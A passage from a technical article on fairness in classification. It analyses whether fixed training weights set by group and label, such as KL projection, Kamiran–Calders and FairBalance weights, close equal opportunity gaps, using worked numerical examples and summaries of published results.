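| First, KL projection | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Second, equal weights | 0.750 | 0.825 | 0.075 |
| Second, KL projection | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.450 |

The projected weights satisfy the constraint exactly in both populations. The projection closes a large gap in the first, but in the second it widens a small gap to 0.45, which harms the group that the classifier already missed more often.

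A developer could not tell from overall accuracy whether the gap had closed or grown. The projection adds almost the same number of mistakes in both cases, raising the total from 194 to 220 in the first population and from 163 to 188 in the second. The developer would have to measure the true positive rates by group.

Kamiran–Calders reweighing has a milder version of the same problem. It lowers the threshold for group 0 to 0.347, so people in that group with a probability of 0.4 are accepted. The threshold for group 1 is 0.586, so people in that group with a probability of 0.6 are still accepted. The gap narrows from 0.40 to 0.25 in the first population but widens from 0.075 to 0.20 in the second. The projection with a slack of 0.05 changes no decisions in either population, because nobody's probability lies between the old and new thresholds. The first population therefore keeps its gap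 of 0.40 even though the weights meet the constraint.

The projection can even create a gap between groups that differ only in size. In the earlier example, group 1 has 800 people, group 0 has 200, and half of each group is positive. If η is also spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, the true positive rate at threshold τ is 1 − τ². With equal weights, both groups have a true positive rate of 0.75. Group 1 has four times as many positives, so the exact projection sets the threshold at 2/3 for group 1 and 1/3 for group 0. The true positive rates are then 0.56 for group 1 and 0.89 for group 0.

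In all these cases, the constraint depends on how many positives a group has, not on how often the classifier misses them. Asiaee and Aryan suggest that their constraint works by shifting training toward the positives of the disadvantaged group. That explanation fits the first population, where group 0 has fewer positives and the lower true positive rate. In the second, group 0 has fewer positives but the higher rate, so the shift favours the group that already has the advantage.

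### What the right thresholds depend on

Zeng and colleagues derive the most accurate group-aware rule for a permitted equal opportunity gap. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of the whole population that are positives of group 1 and of group 0, here 0.24 and 0.08. The thresholds are

p₁/(2p₁ − t) for group 1, and p₀/(2p₀ + t) for group 0

The numbers of positives appear in these formulas, but the direction of the shift depends on t. To find t, one measures the gap at different values of t and picks the one closest to zero that brings the gap within the limit. The result is 0 if the gap is already small enough, positive if group 1's true positive rate is too high, and negative if group 0's is too high. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) also describes the adjustment as depending on the fairness measure, the data distribution and the tolerance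 for unfairness.

These thresholds can be turned back into weights. Using the formula for τ, and leaving negatives unchanged, the weight of each positive must be multiplied by 1 − t/p₁ in group 1 and by 1 + t/p₀ in group 0. The total weights of the two positive cells then differ by

p₁ − p₀ − 2t = 0.16 − 2t

If the totals must be equal, t must be 0.08, whatever the gap is. This gives the rule of Han and colleagues, with its factors of 0.67 and 2. That rule therefore belongs to the best family of thresholds, but the counts of positives determine which member of the family it is.

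For the first population, t = 0.08 is close to the value that closes the gap, 0.09. For the second, t has to be negative. Setting t = −0.03 gives thresholds of 0.471 for group 1 and 0.615 for group 0. The classifier then rejects the ten people in group 0 at η = 0.6, both true positive rates become 0.75, and the number of mistakes rises by only two. The corresponding weights put 0.27 of the total on group 1's positives and 0.05 on group 0's. The difference is 0.22, compared with 0.16 under equal weights, so the weights that close the gap here are further from satisfying the constraint than equal weights are.

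The KL projection does not belong to the family, because its threshold for group 1 corresponds to t = 0.101 and its threshold for group 0 to t = 0.059. When probabilities vary continuously, as Zeng and colleagues assume in their main results, another pair of thresholds will usually give the same gap with fewer mistakes.

A constraint on the predictions themselves cannot move an ideal group-aware classifier's thresholds in the wrong direction. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, prove that the best rule under such a constraint never lowers the threshold for the group with the higher true positive rate and never raises it for the other group. However, lowering a group's threshold admits people who are less likely to be positive, so a smaller share of those accepted turn out to be positive. Yang and colleagues note that in lending this can mean more defaults and damaged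 credit scores among the people the rule was supposed to help.

Counts would be a better guide if the features separated positives from negatives equally well in each group. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) analyses what this requires for a single feature that is normally distributed in each cell. The best group-aware classifier has equal true positive rates at every trade-off between false positives and false negatives only if the groups have the same distance between the average positive and the average negative (in standard deviations of the positives), the same spread of positives relative to negatives, and the same ratio of positives to negatives. Kamiran–Calders weights equalise only the ratio, and Sharma and colleagues criticise them for ignoring the distribution of the features. The exact KL projection doesn't equalise even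 the ratio.

Even when a shift is in the right direction, its effect depends on how many positives are close to the threshold. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues with equal-sized groups, reweighing lowered the log-odds of whichever group had the higher base rate by a similar amount, 0.16 to 0.18. That group's false negative rate rose by 5.3 percentage points when it was group B but by 3.6 when it was group A, because more of group B's positives were near the threshold.

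### Classifiers that cannot see the group

Many classifiers have no access to group membership when they make a decision, often for legal reasons, as in lending. Such a group-blind classifier must treat two people with the same features alike, so the weights of both groups combine into a single shift in the prediction for everyone with those features.

Suppose that, among the positives with a particular set of features, a share s belongs to group 1. The exact projection multiplies the odds for everyone with those features by

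s/√3 + (1 − s)√3

This is below 1 if s is above 0.634. The classifier therefore becomes stricter where group 1 makes up more than about 63% of the positives, and more lenient where it makes up less. The stricter standard also applies to members of group 0 whose features are typical of group 1.

If the features carry no information about which group a positive belongs to, then s is 240/320 = 0.75 everywhere and the odds are multiplied by 0.866. The threshold rises to 0.536 for both groups, so neither true positive rate can increase and both may fall. The threshold rises because the projection also lowers the total weight on positives. The weights of Han and colleagues do not lower this total, and they leave the threshold at 0.5 in this case.

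In the two constructed populations, the weights that had large and opposite effects on the group-aware classifier have no effect on a blind one that sees only which of the table's four rows a person is in. In the first population, the row with η = 0.6 has 60 positives from group 1 and 12 from group 0. After the projection, these positives together weigh as much as 55.4 negatives. The row has only 48 negatives, so the classifier still accepts everyone in it. None of its other decisions change in either population, so the gaps stay at 0.40 and 0.075, respectively.

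Yang and colleagues show that a constraint on predictions has less predictable effects when the classifier cannot use group membership, even if the classifier is the best possible rule under that constraint. Depending on the data, the constraint can lower both groups' true positive rates, raise both, or raise one and lower the other. They attribute this to "masked" candidates, people whose features are more typical of the other group. When a rule becomes stricter for features typical of the advantaged group, it also rejects masked members of the disadvantaged group. The gap may close only because both groups do worse and the advantaged group loses more.

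Weighting can still produce the best blind rule, and the formula that Zeng and colleagues give for this case implies that the factors are the same, 1 − t/p₁ and 1 + t/p₀. But the value of t that closes the gap may differ from the value for a group-aware classifier, and it again depends on measured true positive rates.

### Classifiers that are too simple to separate the groups

A classifier may have group membership as an input and still be unable to treat the groups separately. For example, a rule might be limited to a single income cutoff for everyone. Suppose that just below the current cutoff are 100 people from group 1, of whom 40 are positive, and 50 from group 0, of whom 30 are positive. An ideal group-aware classifier would accept the 50 people from group 0 and reject the 100 from group 1, but the single-cutoff rule has to accept all of them or none. With equal weights it rejects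 them all, because there are more negatives (80) than positives (70).

Tripling the weight of everyone in group 0 had no effect on the ideal classifier, but it changes the shared rule. The positives now count as 40 + 90 = 130 and the negatives as 60 + 60 = 120, so the rule lowers its cutoff and accepts all 150 people. If these people belong to the 1,000-person example, the true positive rate rises by 0.17 in group 1 and by 0.375 in group 0. Total group weight matters when the groups have to share a rule because it determines which group's mistakes count for more. The same arithmetic applies to a group-blind classifier whose features mix the groups.

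Logistic regression with the group as an input is between these extremes. It can raise or lower the log-odds of a whole group, which is the kind of shift that the weights require. Ionescu and colleagues note that their formula for the shift holds in large samples if the model has the correct form and no penalty on its coefficients. If the form is wrong, new weights can also change the coefficients on income and other features, which affects people in both groups in ways that the threshold formula doesn't capture. Each of the single-split trees that Asiaee and Aryan use in boosting is much more limited, since a tree that splits on income cannot also split on group. A sum of many such trees can shift a whole group's score, but only if group membership is among the features.

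Learning algorithms also differ in how strongly they respond to weights. Elkan argued in 2001 that changing the balance of positives and negatives has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. The 2026 simulations by Ionescu and colleagues partly support this. Reweighing did change false negative rates in tree-based models, but generally less than in logistic regression. A model that fits its training data perfectly may hardly respond to weights at all.

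One of their decision trees resembles the second constructed population. Before reweighing, its false negative rates for the two groups differed by only 0.3 percentage points, even though the smaller group had the higher base rate. The Kamiran–Calders weights adjusted for the difference in base rates, and the tree trained with them had a gap of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction.

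## Which guarantees about predictions follow from fixed weights?

The two constructed populations show that fixed weights, which a developer computes from groups and labels before training, cannot guarantee a smaller gap in general. One weaker guarantee holds for any classifier but is useful only at very low error rates. The others depend on the learning method or on how the features relate to the groups.

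### A low weighted error limits the gap

Suppose that each group's positives have the same total weight m, and that all examples within a cell have equal weights. The weighted error e is the total weight of the examples that the classifier gets wrong. It is the sum of four terms:

e = m·FNR₁ + m·FNR₀ + v₁·FPR₁ + v₀·FPR₀

Here v₁ and v₀ are the total weights of the two groups' negatives. No term is negative, so each is at most e, and each group's false negative rate lies between 0 and e/m. The equal opportunity gap is therefore also at most e/m.

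This bound requires no assumption about the features or the learner, but it is usually too loose to help. In the 1,000-person example, the exact projection sets m at 0.145. In the second constructed population, the ideal group-aware classifier trained on these weights has a weighted error of 0.147, so the bound is 1.01. A gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound excludes nothing, although the actual gap is 0.45. In the first population, the bound is 1.43 and the actual gap is zero.

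Rejecting everybody gives a weighted error of 2m, because the classifier misses all the positives and makes no other mistakes. The bound therefore falls below 1 only when the weighted error is less than half of that. To keep the bound at 0.10, the weighted error must be no more than 0.0145. The classifier could then miss 8 of group 0's 80 positives if it made no other mistake on the 1,000 people. In the second population, the classifier makes 188 mistakes.

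Balancing the weights tightens the bound for a given weighted error e. If the two positive cells have different totals, the bound is e divided by the smaller total. That total is 0.08 under equal weights and 0.145 after the projection. But the constraint does not make e small, and the bound depends mostly on the classifier's accuracy.

Even this link does not hold if the weights within a cell are uneven, as they are in boosting. Boosting trains a series of simple classifiers and, before each round, raises the weights of the examples that the combined classifier gets wrong. The projection of Asiaee and Aryan multiplies all the weights in a cell by the same factor, so it balances the cell totals but leaves the weights within each cell as uneven as before.

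In boosting, the weight of a positive example is proportional to exp(−f), where f is the combined classifier's score for it so far. Suppose that 60 of group 0's 80 positives have a score of 2 and the other 20 have a score of −2. The 60 together have about 5% of the cell's weight, m. A new rule that misses exactly these 60 adds about 0.05m to the weighted error, but its false negative rate for the group is 0.75. A valid bound would have to replace m with the number of positives times the smallest weight among them, which makes the bound about 14 times as large here.

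### What logistic regression guarantees

Another kind of guarantee comes from how a particular learner minimizes its loss. Logistic regression gives each person a score, its estimate of the probability that the person is positive, and predicts positive if the score is at least 0.5. In the FairBalance paper, first posted in 2021, Yu and colleagues worked out what weights set by group and label can guarantee about these scores.

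Yu and colleagues assume that the labels are correct and that the data distributions of the groups are independent of each other. The algebra holds without the first assumption, but they make it because equalized odds compares predictions with labels, and can be misleading if the labels are biased.

At the minimum of the weighted loss, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero. For the intercept, the constant term that logistic regression adds to everyone's log-odds, this means that

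Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

where fᵢ is the score of person i and yᵢ is the label, 1 or 0. Yu and colleagues use their second assumption to apply this equation to each group separately. With two groups, there is a way to avoid the assumption. If the model has a coefficient for group membership, and training puts no penalty on it, the derivative with respect to that coefficient gives the same equation for group 1 alone. Subtracting it from the equation for everybody leaves the equation for group 0.

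Now take a single group. Let W⁺ and W⁻ be the total weights of its positives and negatives, and let s⁺ and s⁻ be their average scores. If the weights are equal within each cell, the equation becomes

W⁺(1 − s⁺) = W⁻s⁻

In every group, training makes the total weighted amount by which the positives' scores fall short of 1 equal to the total weighted amount by which the negatives' scores exceed 0.

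The first result of Yu and colleagues follows directly. Suppose that equalized odds holds for the average scores, so that s⁺ is the same in both groups and so is s⁻. Rearranging the equation gives

W⁺/W⁻ = s⁻/(1 − s⁺)

The right-hand side is the same in both groups, so the left-hand side must be too. Equalized odds on average scores therefore requires every group to have the same weighted ratio of positives to negatives. The only exception is a model that scores every positive 1 and every negative 0, because both sides of the original equation are then zero for any weights. Yu and colleagues use this result to explain why models trained with equal weights violate equalized odds when the groups have different base rates.

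Their second result covers the case W⁺ = W⁻, where the ratio is 1 and the equation reduces to s⁺ + s⁻ = 1 in every group. The average odds difference is half the sum of the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. Computed from average scores, it is half of (s⁺ + s⁻) in one group minus half of (s⁺ + s⁻) in the other, which is ½ − ½ = 0. FairBalance therefore balances the labels one to one within each group.

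This second guarantee is limited because the two differences can cancel. Suppose positives have an average score of 0.9 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 0, while negatives average 0.1 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0. Group 1's average is 0.3 higher for positives and 0.3 lower for negatives, so the average odds difference is zero, even though the model separates positives from negatives much better in group 1.

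The one-to-one ratio makes the average odds difference useless as a check on the scores. Let α be the common ratio W⁺/W⁻, and let d be the difference between the groups' average scores for positives. The corresponding difference for negatives is −αd, so the average odds difference is (1 − α)d/2, which is zero for every d when α is 1. With Kamiran–Calders weights, α equals the overall ratio of positives to negatives. That ratio is 0.47 in the 1,000-person example, so an average odds difference of zero there would mean that d is zero.

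### Applying the test to the weight constraint

The first result gives a quick test for any weighting rule. The table shows the weighted ratio of positives to negatives in the 1,000-person example. One new row covers projection onto the equalized odds version of the constraint, which balances the negatives as well as the positives.

| Rule | Ratio, group 1 | Ratio, group 0 | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
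| Equal weight per person | 0.667 | 0.250 | No |
| Half of the weight to each group | 0.667 | 0.250 | No |
| KL projection, positives only, ε = 0 | 0.385 | 0.433 | No |
| Positives split equally, negatives unchanged | 0.444 | 0.500 | No |
| KL projection, positives and negatives, ε = 0 | 0.408 | 0.408 | Yes |
| Kamiran–Calders reweighing | 0.471 | 0.471 | Yes |
| Labels balanced within each group | 1 | 1 | Yes |
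| All four cells equal | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The equal-opportunity constraint fails the test unless the groups' negatives happen to have the same total weight, because it makes the two numerators equal but does not constrain the denominators. Here the totals are nearly equal, at 0.36 and 0.32 before normalisation, so the projected ratios are close. In the earlier example with 800 people in one group, 200 in the other and a base rate of one half in both, equal weights pass the test with a ratio of 1 in each group, but the exact projection changes the ratios to 0.5 and 2.

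Failing the test rules out equalized odds on the average scores, but not equal opportunity, which concerns only positives. With ratios of 0.385 and 0.433, positives could average 0.6 in both groups, while negatives average 0.154 in group 1 and 0.173 in group 0. Passing the test doesn't ensure equal opportunity either, because many combinations of s⁺ and s⁻ satisfy the equation, and each group can have a different one.

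### The experiment on eight datasets

Yu and colleagues tested their weights with logistic regression on eight public datasets. They randomly split each dataset 30 times, using 70% for training and 30% for testing, and reported the median results. Four of the datasets have two protected attributes, such as sex and race, which together define four groups. The gap in the table below is the largest difference in true positive rates between any two groups in the test data.

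| Dataset | Gap: untreated | Gap: Kamiran–Calders | Gap: FairBalance | Accuracy: untreated | Accuracy: Kamiran–Calders | Accuracy: FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| COMPAS | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| German Credit | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
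| Default | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Heart Health | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Students, Portuguese | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Students, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On Adult and on COMPAS, which records whether American defendants reoffended, FairBalance reduced the gap by more than half. Kamiran–Calders weights helped less on those two but reduced the median gap on all eight datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. They also did better than FairBalance on German Credit, although results varied a lot between splits. For equal opportunity, there is little reason in the table to prefer FairBalance. Yu and colleagues recommend it mainly because it did best on the average odds difference of the scores, which they consider more comprehensive because it includes false positives. That reason is questionable because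 the differences being averaged can cancel.

The test on class ratios seems to separate methods that help from methods that don't. Yu and colleagues also tried two methods that delete confusing training examples but do not equalise the ratios. One slightly improved the score-based measures on three of the eight datasets, and the other did so on one. Datasets with larger differences in base rates also tended to have larger violations under equal weights. This pattern fits the algebra, but eight datasets are too few to establish much.

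The guarantee concerns the training data, where the average odds difference of the scores was between 0.00 and 0.02 on every dataset, as predicted. (With more than two groups, Yu and colleagues use the largest difference between any two.) The difference was not exactly zero on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the two protected attributes are correlated. Their model also has only three relevant coefficients for four groups (the intercept and one for each attribute), so training does not force the equation to hold in each group separately.

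The difference was often larger on new people. It rose from 0.00 to 0.05 on Heart Health, which has 297 people, and from 0.02 to 0.09 on German Credit, which has 1,000. It rose only from 0.01 to 0.02 on Adult, which has 48,842. Small training and test samples differ by chance, and no choice of weights can prevent that.

### Equal average scores, unequal decisions

Even on the training data, similar average scores for positives do not guarantee similar true positive rates across groups. In Default, a dataset of 30,000 credit card clients, the positive label means that the client did not default. With FairBalance, the groups' average scores for positives differed by only 0.01 on the training data, but their true positive rates differed by 0.17.

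Both numbers can be right because an average score and the share of scores above 0.5 are different quantities. Suppose every positive in one group scores 0.55. In the other group, half score 0.45 and half score 0.65. The average is 0.55 in both groups, but the classifier accepts all the positives in the first group and half of those in the second.

On the Default test data, FairBalance cut the score gap from 0.08 to 0.02 but raised the gap in true positive rates from 0.04 to 0.17. A developer who monitored only the scores would have reported an improvement and missed the increase in the true positive rate gap.

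The likely cause is the threshold. Most clients in this dataset paid, so an untreated model gives most of them a score well above 0.5 and accepts nearly all clients in every group. Balancing the labels one to one lowers everyone's score, which has the same effect as raising the threshold to the base rate. The cutoff then falls among the scores of many clients who paid, so small differences in the spread of scores affect who is accepted.

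The accuracy figures support this explanation. Accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.69, but the area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.72. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. The model ranked people about as well as before, so most of the lost accuracy must have come from where the cutoff fell in the ranking. Kamiran–Calders weights keep the overall share of positives, and the gaps on Default with these weights were 0.01 in both scores and decisions.

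### Guarantees about the dataset

Other theorems guarantee properties of the weighted data and do not involve a classifier. Celis and colleagues proved two of them in 2020. Both concern the statistical rate, which compares the share of each of two groups that has a given label by dividing the smaller share by the larger. A rate of 1 means the shares are equal. The "80% rule" in American employment law corresponds to a rate of 0.8.

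Their first theorem states that a mixture of their weighted data and a uniform distribution has a statistical rate of at least τ, for any target τ up to 1. Their method then uses this mixture as the starting point for a KL projection, which can pull the rate below the target. The second theorem limits the damage. The final distribution has a rate of at least

τ − 4δ(1 + τ)/(C + 4δ)

where C is the share of the uniform distribution in the mixture, and δ is the largest change that the projection makes to the probability of a relevant cell. With τ = 1 and C = 0.5, this guaranteed a rate of 0.85 for a small version of COMPAS with gender as the protected attribute, and only 0.23 for Adult. The rates that Celis and colleagues measured in the data were much better, at about 0.98 and 0.97.

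To find out whether fair data led to fair predictions, Celis and colleagues trained decision trees on samples from each distribution and tested them on unmodified records. On a larger version of COMPAS, again with gender, an earlier reweighting method gave the data a statistical rate of 0.99, but the trees' predictions had a rate of 0.79, just below the 0.8 that the 80% rule requires. Celis and colleagues' own distributions had rates of 0.97 to 0.98 in the data and 0.85 to 0.88 in the predictions. Without any treatment, the rates were 0.71 in the data and 0.73 in the predictions.

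The treated data produced fairer classifiers, but a good part of the improvement was lost in training, even though the statistical rate is defined the same way for labels and predictions.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* explains one way this loss can occur. Suppose someone alters the training data until the features and labels together are independent of the group. A classifier trained on the altered data would treat the groups alike on data of the same kind. But when it is later used on people whose features are unaltered, those features may still depend on the group, so its decisions may depend on the group too.

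### When features depend only on the label

Fixed weights can guarantee equalized odds under the strong assumption that, once the label is known, the features give no further information about the group. In the lending example, people who repay would have the same distribution of incomes and credit histories in both groups, and so would people who default. The groups could still have different repayment rates.

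Suppose the positives in both groups have the same distribution of features, and so do the negatives. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) proved in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that any classifier that doesn't use the group as an input then satisfies equalized odds. A true positive rate is the share of positives whose features lead to acceptance, so it is the same for both groups. The same reasoning applies to false positive rates. Weights may change which of these classifiers the learner picks, but all of them satisfy equalized odds.

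Since real data rarely satisfy the assumption, Zhao and colleagues tried to create the condition by transforming the features. Two additional models are trained to predict a person's group from the transformed features, one among positives and one among negatives, while the transformation is adjusted to prevent them from doing so. The main classifier is trained to minimise the sum of its false negative and false positive rates, which gives both labels equal importance. Zhao and colleagues proved that if equalized odds holds, this sum is an upper limit on the error rate in each group. This limit resembles e/m, but the inference is reversed, going from equal error rates to accuracy in each group.

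A group-aware classifier also needs the right weights, because otherwise it will use the group to adjust for different base rates. Xi and Yu (2025) proved in *FairReweighing* that Kamiran–Calders weights are sufficient. Their paper is mainly about predicting continuous quantities, but the result also covers classification. The weights give the cell of group a and label y a total weight of P(a) × P(y) and leave the mix of features inside the cell unchanged. By the assumption, that mix depends only on the label. Multiplying P(y) by the share of that label's examples with features x gives P(x, y), so the weighted joint probability of x, a and y is P(a) × P(x, y). The factor P(a) cancels in the probability of a label given x and a, so the predictions of a model that learns the weighted probabilities exactly will not depend on the group. Equalized odds then follows as it does for a group-blind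 classifier.

To illustrate, suppose the 1,000-person example has a single yes-or-no feature, which 75% of positives and 25% of negatives have in both groups. Group 1 then has 180 positives and 90 negatives with the feature, and group 0 has 60 positives and 80 negatives with it. With equal weights, the ideal group-aware classifier accepts people with the feature in group 1 and rejects everybody in group 0, so the gap in true positive rates is 0.75. With Kamiran–Calders weights, among people with the feature, the positives' total weight is 1.41 times the negatives' in both groups. The classifier therefore accepts people with the feature in both groups, and the gap is zero.

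Xi and Yu also ran small tests on real data, using half of each dataset for training and averaging over 20 random splits. On a heart disease dataset, the weights reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.120 to 0.010, while accuracy fell from 0.828 to 0.807. On German Credit, the gap rose slightly, from 0.021 to 0.031, although the average odds difference fell from 0.071 to 0.004. These results are on test data, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover, and real features may not satisfy its assumption.

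The equal-opportunity weight constraint has no such guarantee, even when the assumption holds perfectly. In the earlier example, the groups have 800 and 200 people, and half of each group is positive. Suppose that 60% of positives and 40% of negatives in both groups have a certain feature. With equal weights, the ideal classifier accepts everyone with the feature and no one else, so the true positive rate is 0.60 in both groups. The exact projection halves the weight of group 1's positives relative to negatives and doubles the weight of group 0's. In group 1, the 240 positives with the feature now count as 120, fewer than the 160 negatives with it, so the classifier rejects everyone in the group, with or without the feature. In group 0, even among people without the feature, the 40 positives count as 80 and outweigh the 60 negatives, so the classifier accepts the whole group. The weights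 satisfy the constraint exactly, but the true positive rate is now 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 0, so the equal opportunity gap has risen from 0 to 1.

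## Does it matter why the training data are unbalanced?

Fixed weights depend only on how many people are in each cell, but the same counts can arise in different ways. In the 1,000-person example, 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have a positive label. This difference may be real, or the data may omit many of group 0's positives or record them as negatives. The link between group and label may also be spurious, meaning that it exists in the training data but not among the people the classifier will later be used on. Weights can undo some of these distortions, but if the difference is real, the same weights make the classifier less accurate.

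### The same records with different histories

Suppose that the features in the 1,000-person example sort people into strong and weak candidates.

| Candidates | People | Recorded as positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, strong | 180 | 135 | 0.750 |
| Group 1, weak | 420 | 105 | 0.250 |
| Group 0, strong | 120 | 45 | 0.375 |
| Group 0, weak | 280 | 35 | 0.125 |

With equal weights, the ideal group-aware classifier accepts the strong candidates in group 1 and nobody in group 0. A developer might respond by multiplying the weight of group 0's positives by 8/3, which raises that group's weighted base rate to 0.40, the same as group 1's. The 45 positives among group 0's strong candidates then count as 120 and outweigh the 75 negatives, so the classifier accepts all of that group's strong candidates. It still rejects the weak candidates, and the equal opportunity gap falls from 0.56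 to zero.

The weights can make the classifier more or less accurate, depending on whether the labels in the training data are correct. If half of group 0's true positives were mislabeled as negative, then 90 of the strong candidates and 70 of the weak ones are really positive. In that case, the weights cut the classifier's mistakes in group 0 from 160 to 100. If the labels are correct, the same weights raise its mistakes in that group from 80 to 110.

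The table cannot show which history is true. Jones and Glocker (2025) call this the "no fair lunch" problem in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. They argue that opposing causal explanations can fit any training dataset equally well, and that a method suited to one may be wrong for another. Developers therefore need evidence from outside the dataset, for example from rechecking a sample of the labels.

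### Missing positives and mislabelled positives

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows when a developer can recover the best classifier from distorted records. In its model, the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and errs at random on the same share δ of each group, so the true base rates are equal. Group 1's records are accurate. In one version of the model, some of group 0's positives are missing at random, and in another, some are labelled negative at random. The table above fits the mislabelling version, with δ = 0.25, 30% of each group strong, and half of group 0's positives mislabelled.

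Their reweighting method multiplies the weight of group 0's positives (by 8/3 in the example) so that the group's weighted base rate equals group 1's. Kamiran–Calders reweighing would instead move both groups to the overall base rate.

This repair is exact when positives are missing. Suppose group 0 originally had 160 strong candidates, 120 of them positive, and five of every eight positives are missing from the data, leaving 45 positives and 40 negatives among the strong candidates. Giving each remaining positive a weight of 8/3 brings their total weight back to 120, and the weighted share of positives returns to its true value of 0.75. The same factor works for every combination of features because positives were equally likely to go missing in each one.

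Mislabelling is harder to undo. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a formula for how these distortions change the probability η that someone in group 0 has a positive label:

recorded η = (1 − ν)η / [(1 − c)η + c]

Let ν be the share of positives that are mislabelled, and let c be the share of negatives that stay in the data divided by the share of positives that stay. If nobody is mislabelled, the recorded odds are the true odds divided by c, so one weight can restore the true odds. If nobody is missing, c is 1 and the recorded probability is (1 − ν)η, where η is the true probability. With ν = 0.5, the strong candidates' odds fall from 3 to 0.6, and the weak candidates' odds fall from 1/3 to 1/7. Restoring the true odds would require multiplying by 5 for strong candidates and by 2.33 for weak ones, but a weight set only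 by group and label cannot differ between strong and weak candidates with the same group and label.

The factor of 8/3 still leads to the right decisions, because the probabilities it produces, 0.62 and 0.28, are on the same sides of 0.5 as the true ones, 0.75 and 0.25. Blum and Stangl prove that reweighting recovers the best decisions in their mislabelling model for any ν below 1. The proof depends on everyone being clearly strong or clearly weak. With the weights in the example, the classifier accepts only people whose true probability is above 0.545, so in a population with a smooth range of probabilities it would wrongly reject those between 0.5 and 0.545.

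### When reweighting fails

Reweighting can fail when group 0's data have missing negatives as well as mislabelled positives, because the missing negatives raise the share of positives and can cancel out the effect of the mislabelling on that share. Blum and Stangl give an example in which the features predict the true label perfectly. Scaled to 400 people per group, each group starts with 100 positives and 300 negatives. Group 0 then loses 200 of its negatives, and half of its positives are mislabelled as negative. Its data now contain 50 labelled positives among 200 people, or 25%, the same share as in group 1. Reweighting therefore changes nothing. The 100 true positives in group 0 still have 50 positive and 50 negative labels, so the classifier makes as many training errors by accepting them as by rejecting them.

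A little more mislabelling turns the tie into an error. If 60 of the 100 positives are labelled negative, the data contain 40 positives and 160 negatives. The method multiplies the positives by 4/3, so they count as about 53, fewer than the 60 negatives among the strong candidates. The classifier then rejects everyone in group 0, including the 100 who are truly positive. If no negatives were missing, the weights would give the right decisions, even if some positives were missing and others mislabelled.

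In this example, training with an equal opportunity constraint on the predictions produces the correct rule, which accepts the strong candidates in both groups. A classifier that rejects all the strong candidates in group 0 has a true positive rate of zero there, so under the constraint it must also reject every positive in group 1. Measured against the recorded labels, that classifier makes 140 mistakes, while the correct rule makes only 60.

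The equal opportunity constraint works because positives go missing or get mislabelled at random. The remaining recorded positives are still a random sample of the actual positives, so the recorded true positive rates are accurate even though the recorded base rate is not. In this model, the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the true data, so it also does on the distorted data.

Blum and Stangl prove that training with this constraint recovers the best classifier if two conditions hold:

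(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β⁺(1 − 2ν) − δβ⁻] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β⁻ − δβ⁺(1 − 2ν)] > 0

In these formulas, r is group 0's share of the population, and β⁺ and β⁻ are the shares of its positives and negatives that stay in the data. The top condition ensures that the best classifier makes fewer recorded mistakes than one that rejects everybody. Accepting strong candidates reduces recorded mistakes in group 1 but may increase them in group 0, and the reduction has to be larger than any increase. The bottom condition ensures that the best classifier also makes fewer recorded mistakes than one that accepts everybody. If group 0 is at most a third of the population, both conditions hold for every δ below 1/4, however severe the distortion. Sharma and Deshpande show that the conditions are necessary and sufficient, and that they remain sufficient if the error rate varies from person to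 person but never exceeds δ.

Reweighting does not need these conditions, so it sometimes succeeds where the constraint on predictions fails. Suppose group 0 is 40% of the population, half of its positives are mislabelled, and nobody is missing from the training data. At δ = 0.25, both methods work. At δ = 0.40, the top condition fails and a classifier trained with the constraint rejects everybody, but reweighting still recovers the best decisions.

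| Method | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Mislabelling, with people also missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting group 0's positives | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |
| Equal opportunity constraint on predictions | Recovers under the conditions | Recovers under the conditions | Recovers under the conditions |
| Equalized odds constraint on predictions | Recovers under the conditions | Fails | Fails |

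Equalized odds fails under mislabelling because it also compares false positive rates, which wrong labels distort. In the example at the start of this section, the rule that accepts the strong candidates has a recorded false positive rate of 45/360 = 0.125 in group 1 and 75/320 = 0.234 in group 0. Because these rates differ, the constraint excludes this rule, even though it is the best one.

Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity constraints in all their models. They are right about missing positives, which reduce the share of strong candidates in group 0's records and so make the best rule violate the constraint. But mislabelling alone removes nobody, so strong candidates are still 30% of each group and the best rule satisfies demographic parity. Sharma and Deshpande's conditions for a demographic parity constraint are consistent with this, since they reduce to those for equal opportunity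 when nobody is missing.

### What the assumption of equal base rates does

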